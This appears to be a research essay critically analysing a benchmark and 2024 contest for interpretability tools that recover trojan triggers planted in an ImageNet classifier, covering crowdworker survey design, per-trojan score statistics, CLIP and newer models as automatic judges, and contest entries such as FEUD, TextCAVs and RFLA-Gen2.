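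The bottom row supports including a group that sees photographs. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when they helped people more than the synthetic pictures did. People were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs on the questions they got right. One might object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly for predicting how a network treats natural pictures. This reply is good for a trigger like a fork, which appears in natural pictures, but weaker for a cartoon sticker.

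The advantage disappeared in the occlusion task. A likely reason is that photographs show many things at once, so people can tell what sort of scene activates a unit without knowing which part matters. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to help one group by blurring everything except the most important patch of each photograph, and another by mixing photographs with synthetic pictures. Neither group did noticeably better than the rest. In a trojan survey, photographs of laid tables could similarly leave people unsure whether the trigger is the fork or the plate.

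The number of pictures also affected accuracy. In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues found that people with a single reference picture were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic picture. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating pictures, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%. Several photographs probably help people ignore details that only one of them contains, which is a reason to show ten pictures from SNAFUE rather than one. The 72% for synthetic pictures is ten points below the result for the same layout in the first experiment, although the people and the units differed. Small changes in a survey can evidently move scores that much, so percentages from different surveys shouldn't be compared directly.

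Their question format could be adapted to trojans. Participants would see a tool's pictures for "cicada" and then choose which of two new photographs the classifier labels "cicada". They would not see a list of triggers, which could give them hints. The correct answer would come from the classifier's output instead of the researchers' key, so someone who saw a bowl in the tool's pictures and chose the photograph with a bowl would be right if bowls did cause that label. However, the format would test whether people can predict an error, which they may be able to do without being able to say what causes it.

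### Keeping the answers human

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the quality of their online data more thoroughly than the trojan survey did. Before collecting any answers, they set five rules for excluding people, based on performance in practice, the number of practice rounds, answers to obvious questions, the time taken, and whether someone kept choosing the same side. Participants who saw reference pictures had to answer all four questions in a practice block correctly before they could start. The researchers also repeated the main comparison from the laboratory study on the crowdwork platform and got the same result, which is good evidence that crowdworkers could do this kind of task properly in 2021.

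That evidence is less reassuring now, because a participant can give a screenshot of the question to an AI model and copy its answer. For a survey about what people can see, this is worse than random clicking. Random clicks pull every tool's score towards 12.5%, but an AI model may make the same choice each time. If 30 of the 100 people in a group used the same model and it wrongly answered "bowl", their 30 answers would look like independent human opinions. An attention check with an unmistakable picture wouldn't catch them, since the model would probably pass it.

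Minimum answering times would catch some automated answers, but not those from participants who wait for a chatbot's reply. Researchers could ask participants at the end whether they had used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. They could also put the same questions to several widely used models beforehand. If suspiciously many participants make the same unusual mistake on a question as the models did, they may have used AI, though the same picture can also mislead both people and models.

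A small supervised group would give stronger evidence. Twenty or thirty people could answer the questions in a room without their phones, as Borowski's participants did, and the researchers could compare their answers with those collected online. With so few people, the researchers could detect only large differences on a single trojan. But the group would answer all twelve questions, and a consistent gap between its results and the online results would be a reason to distrust the latter.

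## Working out what the survey results show

People who saw the pictures from all nine tools together picked the right trigger 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The best single tool, the feature-level adversary made by perturbing a generator, scored 47%, and TABOR scored 18%. The table gives the full results from Casper and colleagues as the percentage of people who chose the correct trigger.

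| Trigger | TABOR | Fourier, inner neurons | Fourier, target output | CPPN, inner neurons | CPPN, target output | Adversarial patch | Perturbed generator | Fine-tuned generator | SNAFUE | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 15 | 24 | 19 | 64 | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
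| Strawberry | 47 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar | 28 | 30 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 32 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 45 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork | 1 | 6 | 10 | 39 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple | 8 | 6 | 4 | 47 | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
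| Sandwich | 12 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Donut | 13 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |
| Average, patches | 20 | 11 | 12 | 29 | 62 | 48 | 51 | 42 | 29 | 58 |
| Average, styles | 27 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average, natural features | 9 | 7 | 11 | 33 | 45 | 25 | 80 | 71 | 77 | 81 |
| Average, all twelve | 18 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 37 | 30 | 47 | 42 | 39 | 49 |

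The researchers published the individual scores and the average over all twelve trojans. The averages by kind of trojan, and the intervals and paired differences below, were calculated from the individual scores.

### One average for three kinds of trojan

The 49% is an average of 58% on patches, 8% on styles and 81% on natural features. It depends largely on the researchers' decision to plant four trojans of each kind. It would have been 70% without the styles, and 38.5% with eight styles and the same success rate on each kind.

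This affects one of the paper's main findings, that none of the methods helped people identify trojans more than half of the time. The finding is correct as an average over this mix of trojans. But the 81% is more useful to an engineer who mostly worries about objects in ordinary photographs, and one who worries about textures should expect almost no help from these methods.

Natural features got the highest scores even though the classifier had learned them least well, so a trojan can evidently be easy to find without being very reliable. People chose forks from words and smileys from images, so it would be risky to conclude from their scores that forks are easier to draw than smileys.

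The word lists also differ in difficulty. For the fork, the wrong answers were car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler, so anyone who saw cutlery would have picked the fork. For the apple, the only other fruit was "berries". For the donut, the wrong answers were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie and croissant. Averaged over the nine tools, people chose the fork 44% of the time, the apple 43% and the donut 28%. The tools may have drawn donuts worse, but a list of only baked goods could produce the same gap.

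### Almost nobody recognised the styles

People chose the right style 14% of the time on average across the nine tools, barely more often than by guessing. They did worse when shown the pictures from all the tools together, choosing correctly 8% of the time. Weak triggers can't explain these low scores, because the style trojans had success rates of at least 82%.

The tools that did best on styles mostly did badly on everything else. TABOR had the highest average on styles, 27%, although its pictures look like noise. The CPPN tool that visualises the target output had the highest average on patches but scored 6% on styles. TABOR's best style score was 45% on jellybeans. Its coloured speckle probably looks more like a heap of jellybeans than like most other textures, so I would expect that score even if TABOR had not recovered any of the trigger. SNAFUE and the fine-tuned generator, whose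 pictures look like photographs, both scored 0% on jellybeans.

Styles again proved hard in the 2024 contest. Casper and colleagues' report on it suggests that current tools may be unable to interpret a style, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise these particular ones. To find out which, researchers could show 100 people ten photographs restyled with jellybeans, along with the same eight options. If 90 people chose jellybeans, the problem would lie with the tools. If only 30 did, even a perfect reconstruction would score badly, and the style questions would need replacing.

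Four of the tools also had little chance of finding the style triggers, because they paste small squares into photographs, while the classifier learned each style from photographs that were restyled all over. A square of wood grain in the corner of a picture of a ladle may not set off the trojan, in which case nothing would steer the search towards wood grain. This can't fully explain the failures, because TABOR and the feature visualisation tools could alter the whole picture and they failed too.

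### Noise that scored 47%

TABOR's pictures for the strawberry trojan led 47% of people to the right answer. If 100 people guessed uniformly, the standard error of their score would be √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100), or 3.3 percentage points. The score is therefore more than ten standard errors above chance and would pass an ordinary significance test by a wide margin. Yet Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that TABOR worked.

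They suspect that its noise sometimes just looked more like the trigger than like the distractors. They don't mention the strawberry, but the explanation fits it well, because reddish speckle could lead half of the participants to choose a strawberry even if no strawberry was visible.

TABOR may have partly succeeded on the strawberry. The adversarial patch, which also adjusts pixels, scored 49% on that question, and the fine-tuned generator scored 69%, while the other six tools scored 10% or less. TABOR and the adversarial patch may both have recovered the strawberry's colours from the classifier. But any colourful noise might also score about 48% on this question, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without a control group that looks at noise.

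Distractors can also push scores far below chance. With both CPPN tools, none of the 100 people who saw the pictures for wood grain chose wood grain. Uniform guessing would produce a score of zero about once in 600,000 surveys, but the table has five zeros among the single tools. The smooth CPPN pictures probably looked more like almost anything else on the list than like wood grain. Similarly, the fine-tuned generator scored 1% for the fork because people saw a bowl.

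If everyone had guessed uniformly at random, about 97% of the scores would lie between 6% and 19%. Only 34 of the 108 scores for single tools do. Another 48 are higher, and 26 are lower, although chance would produce only about one score that low. Even the two Fourier tools, which the researchers consider unsuccessful, have ten of their 24 scores outside the range. So a score above 12.5% doesn't establish that a tool works, and the pictures may have contained information even if the score is lower. The standard correction for guessing, which would turn 49% into 42%, doesn't help because it also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess uniformly.

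### Treating the twelve trojans as a sample

Each score has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which measures how much the score might change if another 100 people looked at the same pictures. Somebody choosing a tool wants to know how well it would do on another trojan, which the standard error doesn't measure.

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a researcher who tests people's memory for lists of words. Both the people and the words are samples of those the researcher could have chosen. If the researcher averages each person's score over the words and considers only the variation between people, the result may not hold for other words. Wolsiefer notes that such results generalise to other participants only if those participants see exactly the same items.

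The psychologist Herbert Clark warned about this in 1973. In 2012, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, also by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, still called it a "pervasive but largely ignored problem". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with words and found that, in extreme cases, tests that consider only one source of variation give false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of at least 50%.

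In the trojan survey, the trojans correspond to the words. The scores for the perturbed generator range from 1% on the jaguar to 99% on the sandwich, with a standard deviation of about 37 points across the twelve trojans. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 10.6 points for the average. With a sample of twelve, a 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors on either side of the average, so the tool's average on new trojans of this sort could plausibly be between 24% and 71%.

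Intervals from so few items need care. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes simulated evaluations with as few as three questions. The usual intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, were unreliable for small samples. Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for yes-or-no results, did much better. To apply Wilson's method here, we can count a trojan as found if more than half of the people named it. With the perturbed generator, people found six of the twelve trojans, which gives an interval of 25% to 75%, and the two methods agree closely.

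The first interval assumes that a new benchmark could have a different mix of trojan kinds as well as different individual trojans. If it again had four trojans of each kind, the interval would shrink to roughly 30% to 65%, because the large differences between kinds would no longer add to the uncertainty. The table offers almost no guidance about a fourth kind of trojan, such as one triggered by lighting.

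### Why more people would hardly help

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the same problem for tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population of questions, and separates two sources of error. Adapted to the survey, his formula for the standard error of a tool's average is:

√[(V + W/K) / n]

- V is the variance of the true scores between trojans.
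- W is the average variance of one person's answer about a given trojan.
- K is the number of people who answer each question.
- n is the number of trojans.

Surveying more people reduces only the second term. For the perturbed generator, V is about 0.132 and W about 0.127. With 100 people, W/K is 0.0013, a hundredth of V. Surveying 10,000 people instead would lower the standard error from 10.6 points to 10.5, and surveying ten would raise it to 11.0.

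Judd and colleagues make the same point about statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. When an experiment has few items, or the items vary a lot, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 1. They say this surprises many researchers. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items, so the trojan survey is not unusual in having few items.

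The researchers could have gotten much more precise results from the same number of answers. With 120 trojans and ten people for each, every tool would still need 1,200 answers, but the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. Each person could still answer twelve questions, with different groups seeing different trojans. Planting the trojans would take more work, though. Nobody knows whether one network could hold 120 trojans without losing much more accuracy, so the researchers might need to train several.

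The researchers chose the triggers themselves, so the twelve trojans aren't a random sample, and the interval of 24% to 71% leaves out any error from an unrepresentative choice. That doesn't make the narrower interval from counting only people any more suitable for predicting results on new trojans. The narrower interval is the right one for a contest on a fixed list of trojans, because the contest's rules require only that an entry really scored higher on that list.

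### All nine tools against the best one

The combined pictures scored 48.8% before rounding and the perturbed generator 47.5%, a difference of 1.3 points. Both groups judged the same trojans, so we can compare them one trojan at a time. Miller recommends this because difficulty that affects both sides cancels out. Wood grain, for example, lowers both averages but gives little evidence about which is better.

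The combination did better than the single tool on six trojans and worse on the other six. Its largest gain was 33 points on the apple and its largest loss was 20 points on the clownfish. The standard error of the average difference is about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 10 points in favour of the single tool to 13 points in favour of the combination. Ignoring the pairing by trojan would triple the standard error to about 15 points, but even with the pairing, the results don't show which is better.

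Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the combination's lead over the top tool is not statistically significant, but they still conclude that combinations of methods are the best overall. Comparing the combination with the average score of a single tool, which was only 29%, better supports their advice to use several tools together. An engineer wouldn't know beforehand which tool to trust, and someone who picked one at random would on average do about 20 points worse than someone who looked at them all.

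People didn't make full use of the combined pictures, though. For each of the twelve trojans, at least one tool scored higher on its own than the combination did. Choosing the best tool for each trojan in hindsight would give an average of 72%, which is 23 points above the combination. That average is somewhat too high, since picking the highest of nine scores favours lucky ones, but the gap suggests that the less useful pictures distracted people from the good ones. This is clear with the donut, which 86% of people recognised in the fine-tuned generator's pictures and 45% in the full set.

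### Which published conclusions hold

Comparing the perturbed generator with every other tool in the same way gives the following leads, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Lead of the perturbed generator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generator | 6 | −23 to 35 |
| SNAFUE | 9 | −3 to 21 |
| CPPN, target output | 10 | −11 to 31 |
| Adversarial patch | 17 | −9 to 43 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 23 | 7 to 40 |
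| TABOR | 29 | −2 to 60 |
| Fourier, target output | 36 | 11 to 60 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 36 | 10 to 61 |

The large gaps are fairly reliable. The perturbed generator is clearly ahead of both Fourier tools, and its lead over TABOR falls just short of being clear only because of TABOR's scores on the style trojans, which are probably luck. On the other eight trojans, the lead over TABOR is 51 points, with an interval of 16 to 86. All these intervals should be a little wider, because the perturbed generator was chosen for comparison because it came first, and making eight comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm.

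Casper and colleagues also name the feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE as the best methods. These had the highest averages, but the survey doesn't establish which tool is best. The order of the two generator tools depends on the fork alone, which 1% of people recognised with the fine-tuned generator and 98% with the other. Without that trojan, the fine-tuned generator would lead by 45% to 43%. The CPPN tool for the target output is also a contender, since it had the highest score of any tool on the smiley and on the green star. The green star result is surprising because that trojan works only on wallets and this tool doesn't use photographs of wallets.

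Another published finding is that visualising inner neurons works less well than visualising the target output. Of the two CPPN tools, the one that visualises inner neurons scored 13 points lower, but the interval for the difference runs from −4 to 31. The two Fourier tools have identical averages. These scores therefore give the finding little support, though the researchers' reasons for expecting inner neurons to do worse may well be right.

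The finding that the tools failed on styles is much more secure if it is limited to these nine tools and four styles. No tool led even half of the participants to the right answer on any of the four styles, and the highest score came from pictures that look like noise. It is less certain that the same tools would fail on other styles, since four is a very small sample, but the results give no reason to expect them to succeed.

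Researchers would need many more trojans to tell which of the two generator tools is better. The difference between the tools has a standard deviation of 46 points across trojans. If that is typical, a study would need about 160 trojans to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With twelve trojans, the true difference would have to be about 40 points to have the same chance of being detected.

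## Replacing crowdworkers with automatic judges

A survey with 160 trojans would need 1,600 answers for each tool, even with ten people per question, and a developer would have to pay for new answers after every change to the tool. A program that picks an option based on the pictures could answer the same questions in minutes.

An automatic judge could also repeat the test exactly, because a saved copy of a model will give the same answers to the same questions years later. This doesn't hold for a model that runs only on a company's servers, because the company can change or withdraw it. Adding the missing control groups would cost almost nothing, since a program can judge noise or pictures from a clean classifier as easily as other images.

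### Matching people, including their mistakes

An automatic judge has to give the answers people would give, even when those answers are wrong, because the survey measures whether a tool's pictures help people. For example, the fine-tuned generator's pictures for the fork trigger looked like spaghetti and misled nearly everyone. A judge that answered "fork" would be more accurate than people, but it would overstate how much the tool helps them.

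An engineer who just wants to find bugs might reasonably prefer a program that can recognize a trojan trigger, such as a fork, in an interpretability tool's visualizations. But the program is then part of her debugging method, and its success doesn't show that she could have understood the visualizations herself.

To test whether a judge can replace people, researchers need people's answers to the same pictures with the same options. The 2023 survey provides these answers as 108 scores, one for each pairing of an individual tool with a trojan. A second group of 100 people from the same population should produce scores that correlate with the first group's at about 0.99, so noise in the human data would not explain a correlation of only 0.6 between a judge's scores and people's.

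### How CLIP took the survey

Casper and colleagues tried an automatic judge themselves. They used CLIP, a pair of networks from 2021 that turn pictures and texts into embeddings. CLIP is trained to place a picture's embedding close to that of a caption that fits it, so the two can be compared directly. The procedure had four steps for each question.

1. Embed one of the tool's pictures with the image network.
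2. Embed the eight options. For patches and styles the options were images, so the researchers used the image network again. For natural features they were words, which went through the text network.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the picture and each option, and multiply all eight similarities by a constant.
4. Apply a softmax, which turns the results into confidences that add up to 100%.

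If c₁ to c₈ are the similarities and s is the constant, the confidence in option i is

exp(s·cᵢ) / [exp(s·c₁) + … + exp(s·c₈)]

The constant s strongly affects the confidence. Suppose the similarity is 0.28 for "fork", 0.26 for "bowl" and 0.22 for each of the other six options. "Fork" ranks first whether s is 100 or 10, but the confidence in it falls from 87% to 20%.

For seven of the nine tools, CLIP's score was its confidence in the true trigger, averaged over the ten pictures. The two tools that visualise inner neurons show a different neuron in each picture, so the researchers used only CLIP's confidence in the true trigger for the picture it classified most confidently. This can lower a tool's score as well as raise it. For example, if the true trigger were a fork, and CLIP gave "fork" 20% on nine pictures but "bowl" 90% and "fork" 1% on the tenth, the tool would score 1%, although the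 average is 18%.

These numbers measure the probability CLIP gave to the true trigger, while the human scores are the share of people who answered correctly. If the trigger was a fork, and CLIP gave "fork" 30% and each of the other options 10%, it would score 30%. A hundred people who were just as unsure would score 100% if they all picked the option they thought most likely. Counting how often CLIP's top option was the true trigger would have made the results easier to compare and removed the effect of the constant.

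CLIP also scored the pictures one at a time, while people saw all ten together. If one picture clearly shows a fork and the other nine show nothing, people can ignore the nine, but CLIP's average would be close to 10%.

### Where CLIP and people disagreed

CLIP's average score for each of the nine tools ranged from 6% to 21%, compared with 12% to 47% for people. Its average over all the tools and trojans was 13.4%, about what uniform guessing would give. The table compares CLIP with people on each trojan. The averages over the nine tools are calculated from the published scores.

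| Trigger | People, average | CLIP, average | People, best tool | CLIP, best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 39% | 5% | 97% | 15% |
| Clownfish | 47% | 39% | 93% | 90% |
| Green star | 26% | 4% | 73% | 18% |
| Strawberry | 22% | 2% | 69% | 4% |
| Jaguar | 18% | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Elephant skin | 14% | 8% | 43% | 22% |
| Jellybeans | 16% | 8% | 45% | 22% |
| Wood grain | 8% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
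| Fork | 44% | 3% | 98% | 5% |
| Apple | 43% | 16% | 97% | 80% |
| Sandwich | 43% | 54% | 100% | 95% |
| Donut | 28% | 6% | 86% | 15% |

The fork is the most striking failure. People recognised it easily with several tools, but CLIP's average confidence in "fork" never rose above 5% with any tool. Measuring confidence instead of counting correct answers can't explain this. With eight options, the top one always has a confidence of at least 12.5%, so an average of 5% over ten pictures means that "fork" ranked first for at most four of them.

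The CPPN tool that visualises the target output is an even clearer case. From its pictures, 97% of people identified the smiley and 83% identified the fork, but CLIP's average confidence in each rounds to zero. CLIP did not rank either trigger first for any of the ten pictures, since doing so even once would have raised that trigger's average above 1%. Yet with the same tool, CLIP scored 73% on the clownfish and people scored 75%.

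CLIP learned from captioned pictures, few of which probably resembled these smooth, swirling drawings. The image options may also have hurt CLIP's results on the smiley, since CLIP could have matched a drawing to whichever option had a similar background or style. That can't be the only cause, because the fork's options were words.

For the sandwich trigger, CLIP erred in the other direction, scoring higher than people did. It gave "sandwich" at least 63% confidence with five of the tools, but only three tools led more than 29% of people to choose it. So with at least two tools, CLIP gave high confidence to a sandwich that most people didn't see. It may have favoured the word "sandwich" over the other seven options for almost any odd-looking picture. Running CLIP on shuffled pieces of the same pictures would show whether it did.

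CLIP's ranking of the tools is less clear, because the order of the nine rows in its published results is uncertain. If they are in the same order as the human results, CLIP's ranking is nearly the reverse of people's, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. But CLIP's confidence that the image showed a sandwich would then be 63% for TABOR's noise and only 15% for SNAFUE's photographs, in which 96% of people recognised one. If the rows run in the opposite order, those two confidences are swapped and the rank correlation is about +0.8. The second reading seems more plausible given these numbers, but that is only an inference. Anyone who wants to use the ranking should rerun CLIP on the pictures first.

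Across all 108 combinations, CLIP's individual scores correlate with people's at about 0.0 on the first reading and 0.3 on the second, far below the 0.99 expected from another group of people. A judge can evidently rank nine tools in roughly the right order while being wrong about most of the pictures. The clownfish and sandwich trojans account for more than half of the confidence that CLIP placed in correct answers, so its averages depend mainly on those two.

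Casper and colleagues concluded that people did better and more consistently than automatic judges, and that human trials would remain the best standard until automatic methods improved. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* therefore reports results from 100 human evaluators.

### Captions without a list of options

Outside a survey, people have to describe the pictures without a list of answers to choose from, which takes a long time when there are many searches. In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that a smaller network, a ResNet18, tended to confuse. Each search returned ten photographs. At one minute per set, a person would need about 83 hours to describe them all.

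The researchers tried to automate this step on five of the sets. They used BLIP, a captioning network, to caption each of the ten photographs. They then gave the captions to ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for a short summary of what all or most of the images had in common.

| What the researchers saw in the photographs | Label the photographs helped to cause | What the summary named |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | Carton | Cats |
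| Young children | Tricycle | Children and babies |
| Black and white birds | Killer whale | Birds |
| Parallel lines | Spatula | No clear common theme |
| Red and orange cars | Fiddler crab | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The summaries named objects correctly but left out colours and patterns, which can be the details an engineer needs for debugging. An engineer who read "birds" might paste a robin and a flamingo into some photographs, get no "killer whale" predictions, and conclude that the tool was wrong. If the summary had said "black and white birds", she would have tried a magpie.

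ChatGPT worked only from the captions, so it couldn't identify stripes that BLIP hadn't mentioned. If BLIP described the striped photographs as a fence, a radiator and a shirt, then "no clear common theme" was a fair summary of the captions. BLIP may also have left out the colours, or ChatGPT may have dropped them. Reading the fifty captions would show which.

Casper and colleagues judged a person clearly superior to this combination of models, but the evidence is weak. There were only five sets, and the researchers assessed the summaries themselves. They also had no correct answers to check their own descriptions against, because nobody had planted these weaknesses. Testing the classifier could settle some of the disagreements. If brown birds fool it as well as black and white ones do, "birds" was the better description, but if a chessboard fools it too, neither description was quite right.

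### Testing a newer judge

These results apply to CLIP, BLIP and ChatGPT 3.5, and they are a poor guide to what current models can do. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together and replies in text, can take all ten pictures at once, along with the same question the crowdworkers read. This avoids both averaging over separate pictures and losing detail between captions and summary. The model's answers may still not match people's, and a few problems could make the match look better than it is.

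One problem is that a model whose training data included the 2023 paper might answer correctly from memory, without using the pictures. The paper prints every tool's pictures next to the name of the trigger, and it has a table that pairs the fork trigger with its target class, cicada. Researchers could test for this by giving the model the options and the target class but no pictures. If it still chose the fork for "cicada", they would need new trojans and new human answers to go with them.

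If a researcher simulates 100 participants by asking one model the same question 100 times, the replies may vary less than real people's. The perturbed generator's pictures led 62% of people to choose the smiley because some people saw it and others didn't, but a model that sees it may choose it every time and score 100%. Telling the model to answer as people of different ages and occupations would probably make the replies vary more, but there is no reason to assume they would vary as real people's do. The replies would also share the model's mistakes, so the usual error bars for 100 participants would be far too narrow.

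Researchers would also have to choose the wording of the question, and with only twelve trojans they could easily find one that agrees with people by chance. It would be safer to choose the wording using some of the trojans and measure agreement on the rest. A new tool that makes a new kind of picture would also need its own check against people. CLIP matched people on one CPPN picture set and missed completely on two others, so agreement on photographs from SNAFUE is weak evidence of agreement on drawings or noise.

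Using a judge for every trojan and people for only a sample would keep some of the savings. Suppose a judge gives a tool an average of 60% over 160 trojans. People answer the questions for 30 of those trojans and score 50%, while the judge scored 58% on the same 30. The judge's scores were 8 points too high on that sample, so the corrected average for all 160 is 52%. If the tool's human scores vary between trojans as much as they did in 2023, the 30 human scores alone would give a standard error of about 7 points. With a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the corrected average would have a standard error of under 5 points. A judge that agreed with people as little as CLIP did would not help, and could make the estimate slightly worse.

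People would still have to check the final version of any tool developed using the judge's scores, because a developer who keeps the changes that raise those scores will keep some that work only on the judge. A neural network judge may be as easy to fool with meaningless patterns as the classifier is. The risk is greater if the tool and the judge share a component, for example if the tool uses CLIP to make its pictures look more like nameable objects and CLIP then scores them.

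### Agents that test their own guesses

An AI agent, a model that can run programs and act on the results, could do more than answer the survey. It could run a synthesis tool for "cicada", guess that the trigger is a fork, paste forks into new photographs and count how many labels change. Agreement with people matters less here, because the agent can test its guess on the classifier.

But an agent might succeed without the tool. Given a large collection of cut-out objects, it could paste each one into a few photographs and find the fork by brute force. To measure what the tool contributes, researchers would have to run the same agent with the tool's pictures, without them, and with pictures made for a different class, allowing it the same number of tests on the classifier each time. If the agent found as many triggers without the pictures, it would still be useful for debugging, but the tool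 would not have contributed to its success.

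## Testing new tools with disclosed and secret triggers

In September 2023, Casper and his co-organisers invited anyone with a new tool to try it on the trojaned classifier from the benchmark. Their six-month contest had two tests. The first repeated the survey on the twelve triggers disclosed in the 2023 paper. In the second, which did not involve crowdworkers, entrants had to name four triggers that only the organisers knew.

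### The rules

For the survey, MIT CSAIL's instructions required ten pictures per trojan, or another medium such as text, along with code that reproduced them. The organisers showed each entry to 100 paid workers, who again chose from eight options. The score to beat was 49%, from people who had seen the pictures from all nine 2023 tools at once, so entrants had to do better with ten pictures than the organisers had with about ninety. The best entry would win $4,000. The organisers rejected entries that relied entirely on other people's ready-made code, which is probably why an entrant who used SNAFUE appears only in the results for the secret triggers.

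All four secret triggers were natural features. The organisers published the target classes (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag) but not the objects that made the classifier predict them. Entrants could find those objects "by any means necessary", but had only one guess for each, which they had to submit with their code and a short explanation. Each trigger had a $1,000 prize, to be shared among everyone who named it correctly.

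### Two tools that draw the trigger

Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, is the closest of the new tools to the older ones. Like feature visualisation, it changes a whole picture until the classifier responds strongly to it as an example of the target class. It works directly on the pixels and restricts them as little as possible, slightly penalising fine speckle and randomly shifting and rotating the picture during the search. Tagade and Rumbelow accept that a stronger prior might make the pictures easier to recognise, but they want to avoid shapes that look sensible and don't reflect what the classifier learned.

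Their usual version maximises the target class's score. They found that this tended to hide trojans behind the class's stronger natural features, so for the contest they maximised a cosine similarity instead. They also added a reward for variety among the images, hoping that some would show the trigger. According to Casper and colleagues' contest report, the natural features still tended to dominate. Capturing trojans reliably would probably take larger batches and careful tuning, which could make the tool hard to use on many classes.

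Moore, Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), which has a much stronger prior and works in three stages.

1. Estimate the trigger. The tool optimises an adversarial patch for the target class. It penalises speckle, low contrast and any resemblance to the target class, which it judges from five example pictures supplied by the user.
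2. Describe the patch. A program that uses CLIP writes a caption for it, such as one about a yellow object with a face.
3. Redraw it. A diffusion model, a network that turns noise or rough pictures into realistic ones, starts from the patch and uses the caption as a guide.

The last stage can turn a vague yellow blob into an easily recognisable face. But if the caption is wrong, the diffusion model will draw a convincing picture of the wrong thing. The patch is also 64 by 64 pixels by default, the same size as the planted stickers, and an engineer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't know what size to choose.

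### Two tools that use a clean classifier

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. It estimates how much the idea behind a word such as "sandwich" raises the classifier's score for a class (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, *TextCAVs*, 2024).

1. Learn a translation. CLIP can embed both pictures and words, but its numbers mean nothing to the classifier. The researchers run the same photographs through both networks and train a linear map, h, which converts CLIP's embedding into the classifier's activity in the layer before the output. They train a second map in the opposite direction and penalise the pair if a round trip doesn't return the original numbers. Words can take part in the round trip even though the classifier can't process them.
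2. Convert a word c into a concept vector, v = h(CLIP(c)).
3. Calculate the sensitivity, S = w · v, where w is the list of weights connecting that layer to the output for the class. If S is positive, adding a little of the concept raises the class's score.
4. Repeat for many words. For the contest, a language model supplied words similar to each ImageNet class.
5. Do the same with a clean classifier and rank the words by the difference. Nicolson's entry showed the top five for each trojan.

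Once h exists, testing a new word needs no photographs and very little computing. The comparison with a clean classifier in the last step keeps ordinary associations from filling the list. When Nicolson and colleagues ran the method on a standard ResNet50, the highest-ranked words for "cellphone" included "mp3 player", "phone case" and "walkman". Suppose "phone" has a sensitivity of 9 in both classifiers, while "sandwich" has 0.5 in the clean one and 4 in the trojaned one. "Phone" would rank first in the trojaned classifier alone, but "sandwich" would rank first by the difference between the two classifiers, which is 3.5 for "sandwich" and 0 for "phone".

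For that ResNet50, "apple" was not among the ten highest-ranked words for "bucket", the apple trojan's target class. This is slight evidence that the ordinary association between the two may be weaker than one might fear.

RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues at UNIST in South Korea, improves on the fine-tuned generator from 2023. It still trains an image generator to draw patches that cause the target label without looking like the target class. It now also compares the predictions of the trojaned classifier with those of the clean one, because classes that only the trojaned classifier confuses with the target are a clue to the trigger. For example, ImageNet has no general class for sandwiches, but it does have one for cheeseburgers. A classifier that has learned to label sandwiches "cellphone" may also start to mistake some cheeseburgers for cellphones.

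For natural features, Yun and colleagues checked whether the classifier labeled a generated patch as one of the confused classes. They also measured how confidently the classifier gave the target label once the patch was in a photograph, and they could choose the best patches from several training runs. UNIST (2024) attributes the team's success partly to carefully adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a run.

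### When there is no clean copy

The contest's trojaned network was a fine-tuned version of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet50, which anyone can download, so entrants had a clean network to compare it with. An auditor has the same advantage if a supplier has fine-tuned a public model and says which one. If the supplier trained the network from scratch on private data, the auditor may have nothing to compare it with. She could train her own classifier, but it would differ from the supplier's in many harmless ways, and some of those differences would appear at the top of her list.

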